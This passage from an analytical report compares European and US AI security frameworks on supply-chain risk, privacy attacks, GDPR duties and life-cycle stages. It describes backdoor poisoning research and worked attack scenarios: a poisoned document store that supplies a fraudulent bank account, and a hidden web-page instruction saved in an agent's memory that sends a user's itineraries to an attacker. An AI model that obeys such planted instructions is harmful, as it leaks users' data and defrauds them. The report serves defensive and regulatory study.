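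MITRE's July 2026 revision of the Unsafe AI Artifacts entry shows another limit of R6. A model usually comes with supporting files, such as a template that formats a user's question before the model processes it. An attacker can add an instruction to that template and change the model's answers without exploiting a software flaw. The insurer could require safetensors for the parameters and still load a harmful template.

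### How often attackers succeed

Scans of public models give some idea of how common suspicious files are. In *4M Models Scanned* (2025), the security company Protect AI reported that after six months of scanning Hugging Face, it had examined 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million repositories and found 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious" issues in 51,700 models. If each of these models had its own repository, about 3.7% of the scanned repositories had at least one issue.

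The true share of malicious models is probably much lower than 3.7%, because an honest developer may save a model in a way that could run code, and a scanner would be right to flag it. But such scans look mainly for dangerous code, so they could miss a backdoor in the parameters of a safetensors file.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues measured how much poisoned data an attacker needs. They trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on text that included documents designed to make the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. About 250 of these documents were enough at every model size, although the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up about 0.00016% of the training text.

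This result makes data from outside sources look more dangerous than NIST's taxonomy suggested a few months earlier. Vassilev and colleagues wrote that an attacker might need only a relatively small share of the data. They also cited an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters would need 11 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of training text. An attacker who had to control 0.1% of that would need 11 billion tokens, which would be hard to place unnoticed, whereas almost anyone could publish 250 documents.

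But Souly and colleagues did not test models that large, and producing gibberish is a simple behaviour. A backdoor that makes a model approve fraudulent claims may need more examples. An attacker would also have to get the documents into the training data, which developers filter. The experiment shows that poisoning can work with few documents, but it doesn't measure how often attackers try it.

MITRE's ratings are better evidence of real attacks. MITRE added the sub-technique for agent tools in March 2026 and already rates it as realized, citing a tool that sent email through the Postmark service and stole users' messages. One successful theft is enough for this rating, so it doesn't show how frequent such attacks are.

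### The software bill of materials for AI

A *software bill of materials* (SBOM) lists the components of a piece of software. If someone discovers a flaw in a component, an organisation can search its SBOMs to find which of its programs contain that component. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) has proposed 50 fields that an SBOM for an AI system should include, grouped into seven clusters.

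| Cluster | Fields | What it records | Use to the insurer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | Who made the list, when and with which tool | Shows whether the list is up to date |
| System | 9 | Components and the data that flows between them | Shows what the model is connected to |
| Models | 13 | Producer, version, hash, ancestry, training method and licence | Identifies the model and any model it came from |
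| Datasets | 10 | Source, content, hash, sensitivity and licence | May reveal a doubtful source |
| Infrastructure | 2 | Supporting software and a link to a hardware list | Names the software that loads the model |
| Security | 4 | Controls, certificates and links to known flaws | Leads to a warning if someone has published one |
| Performance | 2 | Security test results and measures such as uptime | Could look good despite the backdoor |

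None of the 50 fields is specifically for the model file's format. The list has a place for a dataset's format, and the insurer might learn the model's format from linked documentation, but a complete list could still omit that the model is a pickle file. This is surprising because ANSSI, one of the agencies that published the G7 text, had advised organisations to forbid pickle two years earlier.

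The list would not reveal the backdoor either. The attacker wouldn't declare it, and an honest company that had adapted the attacker's model might not know about it. The hash would match, because the backdoor was already in the model when someone calculated the hash. The dataset fields could show that the training data came from unchecked websites, but that is true of many models without backdoors.

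The list becomes useful once someone else has found the problem. If researchers published a warning about the model, the insurer could search the list for its name or hash and quickly find every application that uses it. The insurer could also use the ancestry field to find applications built on adapted versions of the model, which may have different names but the same backdoor. Without such a list, the insurer would have to ask every department what it had downloaded.

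These searches are more useful when suppliers disclose more. The G7 group tells anyone compiling a list to mark the hash as unknown if they cannot access the model file. This is likely when a customer uses a commercial model over the internet, because the supplier keeps the file, so lists may have the least information about the suppliers that customers depend on most.

The working group acknowledges that a list alone does not make an AI supply chain secure, and recommends connecting the list to tools that look for known flaws. It also considered a field for how independently an AI system can act, which would help assess the damage from a compromised agent. It decided against a separate field, partly because countries may handle autonomy differently, such as through safety requirements.

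Italy's cybersecurity agency (ACN) and the BSI led the work. The G7 group first set out the idea in June 2025, in BSI's *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Experts worked on the detailed fields, which are voluntary, from August 2025 to February 2026, under the Canadian and then the French presidency. The text came out on 12 May 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance*. A day later, ANSSI congratulated ACN and the BSI on negotiating it, in *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026). The American, British, Canadian and Japanese agencies also co-published the text, and the European Commission collaborated.

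Most of the official groundwork was American. In 2021, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration published the minimum elements of a bill of materials for ordinary software. Two years later, the US cybersecurity agency CISA stated that these lists should also include AI models and the data they depend on, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026). The G7 fields supplement the general ones, so an organisation needs both.

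The general list has since become more international. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, published on 29 July 2026, lists ANSSI, the BSI and ACN among the participating agencies. According to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on minimum elements for a software bill of materials*, the new text replaces the 2021 elements and applies to all software, including AI.

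### Does Europe stress the supply chain more?

ENISA's 2020 report singled out the AI supply chain in its executive summary as an area "of particular significance" and called for a secure European ecosystem that included every part of it. MITRE's data file dates the ATLAS supply chain technique to May 2021, five months after ENISA's report. But many of the oldest ATLAS techniques have the same date, which is probably when MITRE set up the database rather than when anyone first thought of the threat.

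ENISA's emphasis also partly reflected industrial policy. A European ecosystem would reduce dependence on foreign suppliers, but attackers can tamper with European models too. A similar concern appears in more recent European work. For sensitive uses, ANSSI recommends cloud providers that hold its SecNumCloud qualification (R14), and its *Jointly led international publications* lists a November 2025 statement with the BSI on cloud sovereignty.

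ENISA and the BSI include dependence in their threat lists, whereas NIST and MITRE leave it out. The two European agencies did not make this choice fully independently, because Christian Berghoff, a BSI expert, belonged to the working group behind ENISA's report. The difference from the US lists is still real, and it follows from the European agencies' decision to include harm without an attacker.

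NIST, ATLAS and OWASP each have an entry or heading with "supply chain" in its name. None of the names of ENISA's eight categories, the BSI's five groups or ANSSI's three families includes the term, although ENISA and ANSSI discuss the subject at length. Headings are only a rough sign of emphasis, but these make it hard to argue that the American publishers neglected the problem of tampered components.

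ANSSI also refers readers to American work. For attacks on software libraries, it recommends its own digital risk guide or CISA's documentation. For secure development, it lists its own guide alongside publications from NIST, CISA and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. For assessing outside datasets, it suggests either the French data protection authority's criteria or *Datasheets for Datasets*, by Timnit Gebru and colleagues, most of whom worked in the United States. These references show that ANSSI considered the American sources suitable for French organisations, but they don't prove that it took its recommendations from them.

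Other governments have used the American lists in the same way. The Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre matched the risks in its guidance on AI supply chains to NIST's taxonomy and ATLAS (ASD's ACSC, 2025).

European agencies therefore put more stress than American ones on dependence, but not on tampering. The United States also worries about foreign suppliers, but it tends to act through trade and procurement rules instead of threat lists. In 2024, for example, it banned sales of antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky. A European supplier could reduce the insurer's risk of losing access through an American government order, but the insurer would still have to ask who trained the model and on what data.

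## Personal data and privacy attacks

The insurer may not know what data its model learned from, but much of it probably describes people, including their injuries, their addresses and the payments they received. Security specialists and data protection lawyers mean different things by the "privacy" of this data.

### A property of a system or a right of a person

NIST (2025) counts some attacks as a "privacy compromise" even though they expose no one's personal details. One such attack, *property inference*, reveals something about the training data as a whole, such as the share of records that come from smokers. That figure identifies no one, but the data's owner may want to keep it secret.

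OWASP's *LLM02:2025 Sensitive Information Disclosure* covers health records and other personal details, along with business secrets, passwords and legal documents. Disclosure can happen without an attacker, for example when a user types confidential details into a chatbot that later repeats them to someone else.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people rights over information about them, including rights to see it, correct it and in some cases have it erased. An organisation can break this law without leaking anything, for instance by training a model on customers' emails with no legal basis. A model can also produce false information about a person without being attacked or revealing a secret. Leautier (2025), in *Foray into the security toolbox of large language models (1/2)*, recalls that Microsoft's Copilot attributed crimes to a journalist who had only investigated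 them.

| Event | NIST's privacy compromise | OWASP's sensitive information disclosure | Data protection law |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rival copies a model that holds no personal data | Yes | Partly, as a leak of trade secrets | No |
| An attacker learns what share of the training records come from smokers | Yes | Only if the figure is confidential | Usually not |
| An attacker works out that a patient was in the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
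| A chatbot tells an employee a colleague's salary by accident | No | Yes | Yes |
| A chatbot falsely calls a journalist a criminal | No | No, but OWASP lists misinformation | Yes |
| A company trains a model on emails without a legal basis | No | No | Yes |

### Security as a duty under the GDPR

Article 5 of the GDPR lists security among the principles for handling personal data, alongside others such as accuracy and collecting no more than necessary. ENISA, in its 2020 report, called this a conceptual shift because security had been a technical addition and became a precondition under the GDPR. Handling personal data without appropriate security is therefore unlawful.

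Article 25 requires organisations to build in data protection from the design stage, for example by replacing names with codes. Article 32 requires security measures to match the risk to people's rights and freedoms. Organisations must consider how likely and how severe the harm would be, but they may also consider cost and what current technology can do.

ENISA concluded from Article 32 that security protects "the unconstrained exercise of individuals' rights" as well as the information itself. If photographs leak from the hospital with the mole classifier, the hospital loses control of some files. On ENISA's view, it should also consider how the leak affects patients, some of whom may avoid future screening for fear that an employer will see the results.

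Suppose a hospital puts the chance of a leak at 2% a year and its own loss at €200,000. Its expected loss is €4,000 a year, so a safeguard that costs €10,000 a year would not seem worth buying if the hospital ignored everything its patients would lose. ENISA argued that companies that weigh only their own losses can put off security indefinitely, and that the GDPR offers a solution by making security a legal principle.

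ENISA's classification hardly reflects this idea. Its six asset classes do not include people's rights, and ENISA states that the report does not address GDPR compliance "in any way". The working group included an expert from Italy's data protection authority, which may explain why the report contains the passage.

ANSSI separates security from privacy even more sharply. Its guide to generative AI expressly excludes privacy and personal data and refers readers to other sources. A French company could therefore secure its system by following all 35 recommendations and still hold personal data unlawfully.

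### The CNIL's risk method

In France, the data protection authority, the Commission nationale de l'informatique et des libertés (CNIL), fills this gap. It is also the source of ANSSI's three families of attack. *Sécurité des systèmes d'IA* (2022), a dossier from the CNIL's research laboratory, sets out a method for assessing risk in five questions. It also gives an example of membership inference. Researchers train a model on patients' records to set the difficulty of a computer game for people with Alzheimer's disease, so learning that someone's record was in the training data reveals their diagnosis.

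The answers in the last column are illustrative.

| Question | What it establishes | The Alzheimer's model |
|---|---|---|
| Who? | The source of the risk | An insurer that wants to avoid expensive customers |
| How? | The weaknesses, and the attacker's knowledge and limits | Queries to a model that returns confidence scores |
| Why? | The attacker's aim | To learn who has the disease, a loss of confidentiality |
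| On what data? | The kind of personal data | Health data, which has special legal protection |
| With what impact? | The consequences for people | Distress, or refusal of insurance |

The organisation then rates each risk by severity and likelihood. Severity has four levels, from negligible to maximum, and depends on the physical, financial or emotional harm to the people whose data is involved. A membership inference attack on a model for a serious illness could rate high even if it cost the hospital nothing. Disabling a system that reads emotions from faces might rate low, although the owner could lose a lot of money. NIST's taxonomy covers both kinds of attack but doesn't rank them by harm.

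Under "how", the CNIL considers when the attack happens and what the attacker knows, much as NIST does. It also considers what other options the attacker has. For example, someone who wants patients' names may find it easier to steal the database than to query a model thousands of times.

The CNIL repeats this warning in *Ensuring the security of an AI system's development*, guidance it updated in January 2026. According to the CNIL, the most likely risks today concern ordinary components such as backups and interfaces. It advises developers to combine a conventional security analysis with one specific to AI, and to choose measures that fit the risk. It names three objectives: keeping data confidential, keeping the system accurate and intact, and securing the wider computer system.

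Some of the measures can work against each other. The CNIL recommends telling users how confident a model is so that they can spot errors, but confidence scores also help an attacker with membership inference. It suggests storing health data separately, but warns that this may show an intruder where the most sensitive records are. The CNIL leaves these choices to the organisation responsible for the data, which must justify them with its own risk analysis.

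The checklist that accompanies the CNIL's *Development of AI Systems* (2026) has eleven parts, only one of which covers security. Others cover the legal basis, how long to keep data, and how to answer people who exercise their rights. Developers should ask, for example, whether an age range would serve as well as a full date of birth. Using an age range would limit the damage from a leak, but the question would apply even if a leak were impossible.

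### One attack in two situations

Suppose an attacker has the details of 10,000 people and wants to know which were in the training data for the Alzheimer's model. The attack flags 10% of the people who were in the data (the members) and 1% of those who were not. How far the attacker can trust a flag depends on how many of the 10,000 were members.

| | Half are members | 1% are members |
|---|---|---|
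| Members | 5,000 | 100 |
| Members flagged | 500 | 10 |
| Non-members flagged | 50 | 99 |
| Chance that a flag is right | 500 / 550 = 91% | 10 / 109 = 9% |

In NIST's taxonomy, both situations are membership inference (NISTAML.033). Researchers measure these attacks with a game in which the attacker guesses whether a given record was in the training data. In the usual version, a coin toss decides whether it was. The game is useful for comparing attacks and defences, but it assumes the first situation. An attack that scores well in the game may reveal much less about a large population with few members in the training data.

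The main technical defence, *differential privacy*, also does not account for the starting share. It adds random noise during training so that no single record can change the result by much. In its basic form, it limits an attack to flagging members at most e^ε times as often as non-members, where ε is a number the organisation chooses. The attack here flags members ten times as often, so it could not work as described against a model with ε below about 2.3, the natural logarithm of 10. NIST notes that organisations often choose much larger values to keep their results accurate, and cites an ε of 19.61 for the 2020 US census. Taken at face value, that would allow a ratio of about 330 million. NIST therefore recommends testing the actual leakage as well as relying on the theory.

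A data protection regulator would consider the risk to the people whose data is involved. Under the CNIL's method, severity is about the same in both situations because a revealed diagnosis does the same harm, but likelihood differs greatly. In the first, the attacker can be fairly sure of 500 people's diagnoses, and it would be hard to defend that risk as acceptable.

The second situation is less clear, because a flag is usually wrong but still raises the chance that a person was a member from 1% to 9%. If an insurer refused all 109 people with a flag, it would refuse 99 who were never in the study. A researcher testing the attack would count those 99 as errors. A regulator would also see them as people wrongly linked to a disease, and the CNIL tells organisations to treat inferred information as personal data.

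The attacker may also be able to turn the second situation into the first. Suppose a receptionist has a list of 200 people who visited the clinic, including all 100 members. The same attack on the same model, applied to this shorter list, flags ten members and one non-member, so 91% of its flags are correct. A regulator therefore has to consider who might attack the model and what they already know, as well as the error rate.

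### Does a trained model contain personal data?

The GDPR clearly covers the patients' records, but it is less clear whether it also covers a model trained on them. In 2024, Europe's national data protection authorities had no common answer. Ireland's authority asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which works to keep their application of the GDPR consistent. The EDPB answered in December 2024 in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects*.

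Information can relate to a person even in encoded form, so a model may count as personal data. One argument against this is that a model consists of numbers, with no row for a particular patient, and the EDPB accepts that models usually don't contain separate records. But researchers have recovered training data from some models. The CNIL's 2022 dossier cites a finding that at least 0.1% of the texts generated by GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, contained long passages copied from a training document.

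The EDPB concluded that authorities must decide case by case. Some models can never count as anonymous because their purpose is to reproduce information about someone, such as a model trained to imitate a particular person's voice. Any other model trained on personal data is anonymous only if two likelihoods are both insignificant:

- that someone could extract the data directly from the model;
- that someone could obtain it through queries, on purpose or by accident.

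The assessment has to include every means that anyone is reasonably likely to use, and to consider people who were never supposed to have the model. The likelihood must also be insignificant for every person in the training data, so a low average risk isn't enough if one patient with a rare disease is easy to identify.

The EDPB doesn't say what percentage is "insignificant". The Alzheimer's model would almost certainly fail the test if a flag were right 91% of the time. At 9% the result is debatable, and it could depend on whether a list like the receptionist's is realistically available. The factors the EDPB lists include the extra information an attacker could get and the cost of getting it.

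The CNIL has since turned the opinion into a procedure in *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026). Developers first look for signs that a model may have memorised people's data, such as rare or duplicated records, or many parameters for the amount of data. One example is a model that recognises household appliances from electricity use. If only a few homes in the training data have a certain appliance, the model may be noticeably more confident about those homes, which reveals that their data was used in training.

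In most cases developers then have to attack the model themselves, starting with the easiest methods. The CNIL describes a hospital that trains a language model on public text and then on medical reports. Simple queries extract personal data from the public text. The hospital can stop there and assume that the medical reports are just as easy to extract, or try harder attacks to find out. More testing may justify lighter safeguards, but it can't prove that a model is safe because, as the EDPB points out, a model that withstands known attacks may still be vulnerable to others.

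Regulators need technical taxonomies for this work. The EDPB's suggested tests include membership inference and data reconstruction, which both appear in the index of NIST's taxonomy. A footnote in the EDPB's opinion cites the taxonomy's 2023 edition.

### What this changes for model theft

In 2022 the CNIL saw model extraction mainly as an intellectual property and trade secret issue, except for methods that keep raw records among a model's parameters. The EDPB's reasoning greatly widens that exception, because any type of model may now count as personal data if someone could realistically recover people's details from it.

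The GDPR doesn't apply to a stolen model if the model is anonymous. Otherwise, the thief also has personal data. According to the CNIL, when someone extracts such data, the provider must consider whether this is a personal data breach, document it, notify the CNIL within 72 hours if people are at risk, and inform those people if the risk is high. The theft of a whole model that contains personal data would probably lead to the same duties.

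The CNIL may also require the provider to retrain or remove the model in serious cases. But a provider that tested its model properly may escape liability for a breach if an unforeseeable new technique later makes extraction possible.

Model theft can also undo a claim that a system is anonymous. A provider may run a model that contains personal data inside a system that filters answers and restricts access. The CNIL accepts that using such a system can fall outside the GDPR, but only if attack tests support the claim and no user, even a malicious one, could realistically obtain the model. A thief can run the model without the filters and query it without limit. The provider therefore needs to protect the parameter file to support its legal case for anonymity, as well as to protect its investment.

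Someone who copies a model through queries gets a replica that may not contain the patient records the original memorised, while someone who takes the model file with an administrator's password gets everything it memorised. Taking the file is likely to be worse for the patients, yet it may fall outside NIST's taxonomy.

### NIST's other privacy work

NIST recognises both meanings of privacy. According to a footnote in its taxonomy, the theft of a model may also count as a "cybersecurity-related privacy event" if it leads to harm such as identity theft. The footnote cites NIST's Privacy Framework of January 2020, which covers the problems people can experience when organisations handle their data, including when no security measure has failed.

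NIST had a way to think about harm to individuals before ENISA published its report, which considerably narrows the difference between the European and US approaches. However, NIST put it in a separate document from its attack taxonomy. ANSSI and the CNIL divide the work in much the same way. Comparing the CNIL's guidance with NIST's taxonomy alone would therefore give the false impression that NIST had overlooked harm to individuals.

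The remaining difference is legal. The Privacy Framework is voluntary, so it gives individuals no right to complain and regulators no power to order changes. Americans have enforceable privacy rights in some areas, such as health care, but these come from other laws. The difference affects *machine unlearning*, which removes the influence of a person's data from a trained model. NIST describes it as a technique that would let users ask for removal, and companies may decide whether to offer it. Under the GDPR, a patient may have a right to erasure, so the CNIL tells developers to plan for retraining. If retraining would be disproportionate, it tells them to filter the model's answers instead, preferably with a general rule against revealing personal data rather than a blacklist of the people who complained.

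## The stages of an AI system's life

An AI system doesn't always move straight from design to retirement, since a request for erasure can lead to a model being retrained long after its release. ENISA, NIST and MITRE all arrange threats in some kind of sequence, but their sequences describe different things.

### Three kinds of sequence

ENISA follows the life cycle, the stages in which an organisation builds and runs a system. NIST mainly classifies attacks by when they happen. ATLAS follows the attacker's steps, from gathering information to doing damage.

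Suppose a car park operator trains a camera system to recognise vehicles with a permit. An attacker adds doctored pictures to a public image collection that the operator uses, so that the model will accept any car with a yellow sticker.

| Event | ENISA's stage | NIST's stage | ATLAS tactic |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker finds out which collection the operator uses | None | None | Reconnaissance |
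| The attacker adds the doctored pictures and the operator downloads them | Data ingestion | Training | Resource Development |
| The operator trains the model | Model training | Training | None |
| The operator installs the model | Model deployment | Deployment | None |
| The attacker parks free with a sticker | Model maintenance is the nearest | Deployment | Impact |

ENISA's sequence doesn't include the attacker's research, and ATLAS has no stages for the operator's work. NIST classifies backdoors as poisoning, which it places in training, although the attacker must also trigger the backdoor once the system is running, for example with a sticker.

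The ATLAS tactics also follow only a loose order. MITRE describes poisoning a model as a way to prepare an attack (AI Attack Staging), and leaving poisoned training data in place as a way to keep a foothold (Persistence). An "early" threat could therefore be one that arises early in a project, takes effect before release, or is used at the start of an attack. A security team would need different people to deal with each.

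### ENISA's twelve stages

The hospital with the mole classifier would go through ENISA's stages roughly as follows.

| Stage | What the hospital does |
|---|---|
| 1. Business goal definition | Decides that the model should separate harmless from suspicious moles |
| 2. Data ingestion | Collects photographs from its clinics |
| 3. Data exploration | Looks for gaps, such as too few photographs of dark skin |
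| 4. Data pre-processing | Removes names, has doctors label the photographs and adds rotated copies |
| 5. Feature selection | Keeps useful measurements, such as a mole's width, and drops others |
| 6. Model selection or building | Chooses a type of model and a way to train it |
| 7. Model training | Adjusts the model's parameters to fit the photographs |
| 8. Model tuning | Adjusts settings that the model can't learn from the data |
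| 9. Transfer learning | Takes a model that someone else has trained and trains it further |
| 10. Model deployment | Connects the model to the clinics' software |
| 11. Model maintenance | Watches for changes, such as new cameras, and retrains if necessary |
| 12. Business understanding | Works out whether the model is worth its cost |

ENISA uses the stages to find the assets that need protection and to give each asset an owner. One annex matches assets to stages, and another matches threats to stages. Labelled data, for example, belongs to the pre-processing stage, so a hospital can make whoever is in charge of labelling responsible for protecting the labels.

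ENISA did not intend the numbered stages as a strict sequence. It accepts that some projects skip stages, that tuning usually overlaps with training, and that transfer learning can count as part of training. Business understanding is the last stage, but ENISA advises estimating a model's value before deployment and checking it afterwards.

Nine of the twelve stages come before anyone uses the system, and none specifically covers everyday use. ENISA's introduction to the life cycle mentions both operation and disposal, but neither became a stage. The missing operation stage matters more now than it did in 2020, because prompt injection happens while people are using a system. Disposal can matter too, because if the hospital sold an old server without wiping it, the buyer could get a model that had memorised patients' data.

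### What "deployment" means

ANSSI divides an AI system's life into three phases, called training, deployment and production. During deployment, an organisation integrates the trained model and tests the system, and in production it opens the system to users. NIST has only training and deployment, and its deployment stage is the period when the model is in use, which ANSSI calls production. A French engineer who reports a problem "during deployment" may mean that no user has seen the system yet, while an American colleague could take it to mean that customers are affected.

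| Document | Before training | Building | Release | Use | Retirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ENISA, 2020 | Business goal definition | Eight stages, from data ingestion to transfer learning | Model deployment | Model maintenance, in part | None |
| BSI guide | Planning and development | Planning and development | None | Operation; use | None |
| ANSSI guide | None | Training | Deployment | Production | None |
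| NIST taxonomy | None | Training | None | Deployment | None |
| 2023 multinational guidelines | Secure design | Secure development | Secure deployment | Secure operation and maintenance | None |
| ETSI baseline | Secure design | Secure development | Secure deployment | Secure maintenance | Secure end of life |

ANSSI recommends a separate environment for each phase, with its own network, storage, user accounts and passwords (R12). Each should also have its own physical servers or hypervisors, the software that runs virtual machines. An intruder who breaks into the test servers then can't easily reach the live system. The separation also suits how organisations work, since different people usually need access in each phase. But ANSSI offers its life cycle only as an example, and it tells organisations to start their risk analysis before training, when none of the three phases has begun.

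NIST uses a finer sequence when it discusses defences. Vassilev and colleagues group protections against direct prompt injection by whether developers apply them during pre-training (learning from a huge body of general data), post-training (adjusting the model's behaviour), evaluation or deployment. They also point out that, for generative AI, different organisations often carry out different steps. An attack during one company's training may therefore cause harm in another company's product.

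Since January 2025, the BSI has listed the risks in each category in the order they arise in the life cycle. Its guide distinguishes when a risk can occur from when someone has to act against it, which may be much earlier. A hospital, for example, has to remove patients' names from the training data before it trains a model that could leak them.

OWASP's top-ten lists rank risks by priority instead of grouping them by stage. However, the poisoning entry in the 2025 edition for language models covers the stages of pre-training, fine-tuning (further training for a particular task) and embedding (turning documents into numbers so that a program can search them).

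The 2023 *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development*, which ANSSI and other agencies signed, divide an AI system's life into four phases. ETSI's baseline standard for AI security, which grew out of a British code of practice with thirteen principles, adds a fifth phase for the end of a system's life. Both texts broadly match ANSSI's account of what happens between training and retirement, but they make design a separate phase. Their phases also overlap. Sotiropoulos notes in the *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* that the code's ninth principle, on testing, belongs to development but is also very important for deployment.

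### A poisoned document

Many chatbots search a collection of documents before they answer. Suppose a wholesaler's assistant answers staff questions from a collection of supplier files, and an attacker adds a false notice to the files with a new bank account number for one supplier. When an employee asks where to send that supplier's payment, the assistant gives the attacker's account number.

After a model has finished training, an attacker can still corrupt data that the system relies on, without changing the model's parameters. Vassilev and colleagues call this "knowledge base poisoning" and classify it as indirect prompt injection, an attack on a deployed system. They cite research in which a single crafted document was enough to produce several kinds of harmful behaviour. The BSI groups the same attack with poisoning. ENISA defines data poisoning as tampering with training or validation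 data, which excludes tampering with a knowledge base.

ANSSI's families fit poorly too, because the attacker didn't tamper with the training and the only query came from an honest employee. ANSSI's closest match is its scenario of an outside resource that returns malicious content. ATLAS has a closer technique, defined in MITRE D3FEND's *AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning*, in which an attacker places content where an agent's tools will retrieve it. The content may be false information or hidden instructions, so ATLAS would cover the notice even though it contains no command.

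Where the notice is matters more than whether it counts as poisoning or prompt injection. The wholesaler can delete it, and the assistant will stop repeating the false number. If the model had learned the number in training, the wholesaler might have to retrain it. ANSSI makes a similar distinction for access rights. An organisation can decide which employees may see a document in the store, but it can't restrict access to individual facts once a model has learned them.

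### A model that learns from its users

Conversations can also become training data. Suppose a bank retrains its customer assistant every month on what customers wrote. In November, an attacker opens several accounts and sends messages written to teach the assistant to recommend a fraudulent investment. The bank includes these messages in its December training run, and the assistant begins to recommend the investment.

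The attacker only sent messages to a running system, a capability NIST calls query access. Because the bank trains on the messages, the attacker also gains some control over the training data. NIST would class the attack as poisoning and place it in the training stage, although the attacker acted only while the assistant was in use. Vassilev and colleagues describe a related attack on human feedback, the ratings that developers use to adjust a model's behaviour. An attacker who tampers with those ratings can plant a word that later gets past the model's restrictions.

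ENISA's list had already partly covered this problem. One entry describes users who change a model's input in a way that ends up "de-training" the model.

ANSSI strongly recommends against retraining a model directly in production (R21). It also advises against online learning, in which a model learns from inputs as they arrive. Tay illustrates the risk, since nobody checked users' inputs before it learned from them. ANSSI does allow retraining, for instance every month or when performance falls below a threshold, but in the training environment and with selected and tested data. The new model should then go through all three phases again.

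This advice assumes that most models don't need regular adjustment. That is reasonable for the kind of system ANSSI had in mind, such as an assistant that summarises documents, but less so for a fraud detector, because fraudsters keep changing their methods. ENISA, which mainly considered predictive models, describes retraining on recent data as a popular way to keep up with such changes. The bank could follow both agencies by retraining its fraud detector often but offline, though there would be some delay before the detector learned about a new fraud.

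ANSSI's advice also depends on the checks being good enough. Suppose the bank collects a million conversations in a month, 250 of them malicious, and a reviewer reads 1,000 at random. The chance that the reviewer sees at least one malicious conversation is 1 − (1 − 0.00025)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 22%, and the reviewer would still have to recognise it. Separate environments don't help much, because the bank itself moves the conversations from one to the other, but they do give the bank time to filter the data and test the new model before customers use it.

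A customer who rents a model has less control because the supplier decides when to retrain it. The customer can only choose a supplier whose terms exclude its conversations from training. A bank that trains its own model also has to consider confidentiality. If it trains the model on a manager's questions about planned redundancies, an employee may later be able to extract that information. ANSSI therefore tells organisations to reconsider access rights whenever they retrain a model.

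### An agent with lasting memory

Some AI agents save notes about a user and reread them in later sessions. Suppose an agent that plans travel reads a hotel's web page in March. An attacker has hidden an instruction on the page to remember that the user wants every itinerary copied to a certain email address, and the agent saves this as a note. By June the hotel has removed the instruction, but the agent still has the note and sends the user's next itinerary to the attacker.

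Nobody has retrained the model, so the agent's owner may have followed R21 fully. ANSSI's advice defines learning as a change to the model's parameters, but an agent with memory can learn without such a change. The note works much like a backdoor, because it stays hidden until the user does something that makes it relevant. It usually affects fewer people, though. MITRE D3FEND's *Memory* describes such memories as part of a database for one user, whereas a backdoor in the parameters affects everyone who uses the model.

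Vassilev and colleagues mention that agents may have memory, but the 2025 index has no separate number for memory poisoning. They would probably class the travel case as indirect prompt injection. That label describes how the note got in, but not why the attack still worked three months later.

ATLAS handles context poisoning better. MITRE D3FEND's *AI Agent Context Poisoning* distinguishes text in an agent's memory from text in the current conversation thread. According to insidejob's copy of that entry, ATLAS puts both under Persistence. That tactic describes what the attacker gains, a lasting hold on the system, and it applies whether or not anyone has trained a model.

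A filter that checks only new input could miss the note in June, because by then it comes from the agent's own memory. Schneider, in *Memory poisoning in AI agents*, therefore argues that defences against prompt injection are not enough, and recommends recording where each memory came from. The travel agent could then see that the instruction came from a hotel's website, not the user.

| Case | NIST's stage | What the attacker changes | How to undo it |
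|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned document | Deployment | The document store | Delete the document |
| Retraining on conversations | Training | The model's parameters, at the next training run | Go back to an earlier model or retrain |
| Poisoned memory | Deployment | The agent's notes | Delete the note |

In all three cases, the attacker gets text into a system that is already in use. "Training time" and "run time" are still useful terms for a model that is trained once and stores nothing its users enter. For other systems, an incident report should also state what the attacker changed, because that determines how to repair the system.

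### Are twelve stages better than three?

Dividing the life cycle into more stages makes it easier to say who is responsible. If someone changes the labels on the hospital's photographs, "training" could point to a data engineer, a doctor or the company that supplied the software. "Pre-processing" narrows the search to the people who handle labels. Transfer learning overlaps with training, but making it a separate stage is also useful because it marks the point where another organisation's model enters the project.

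Dividing an AI system's life into twelve stages creates a lot of work and repetition. Matching 74 threats to twelve stages requires 888 decisions, compared with 222 for three phases. Some of these decisions add little information. For example, ENISA describes the disclosure of personal information as a threat at every stage, so the hospital can't use the stage to decide who should prevent it.

Several stages also fit language models badly. Feature selection makes sense for a table of measurements, where a developer can drop a column. A language model learns which patterns in a text matter, and ENISA acknowledges that developers using deep learning, the method behind such models, may skip this stage. ENISA's account of data exploration also mainly concerns tables of numbers. None of the twelve stages is specifically for human feedback, writing a chatbot's standing instructions or connecting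 it to documents and tools, though a company that buys a ready-made model may do little else.

The BSI avoids some of these problems by assigning countermeasures to developers, operators and users. It defines a developer as including anyone who configures a model for a particular purpose, even by writing instructions for a chatbot. The wholesaler would therefore be both a developer and an operator, although it has never trained a model. These roles are more useful to the wholesaler than a list of stages, most of which took place at another company.

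ENISA's twelve stages are still worth the effort for an organisation like the hospital, which collects its own data and trains its own predictive model. For most users of language models, ANSSI's three phases and the BSI's three roles would be enough, provided that someone also takes charge of the document store, the agent's memory and the system's disposal.

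## Certification and legal duties

Sensible advice, such as putting someone in charge of a document store, becomes a requirement only when a law or contract makes it one. The organisation then needs a control that meets the requirement and a test of whether the control works. It may also want a certificate, so that customers don't have to repeat the test.

Suppose a company sells software that scans CVs, predicts which applicants will do well and retrains on interview results. A private college wants the software to favour its graduates, so it poisons the training data by bribing a clerk at one of the company's clients to record invented graduates as successful hires. The table shows how far certification and legal duties on the European and US sides covered data poisoning by December 2026.

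| Step | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Article 15 of the AI Act names data poisoning | NIST's taxonomy lists it as NISTAML.013 |
| Requirement | Binding on high-risk systems from 2 December 2027 at the earliest | None in general federal law, but contracts can impose one |
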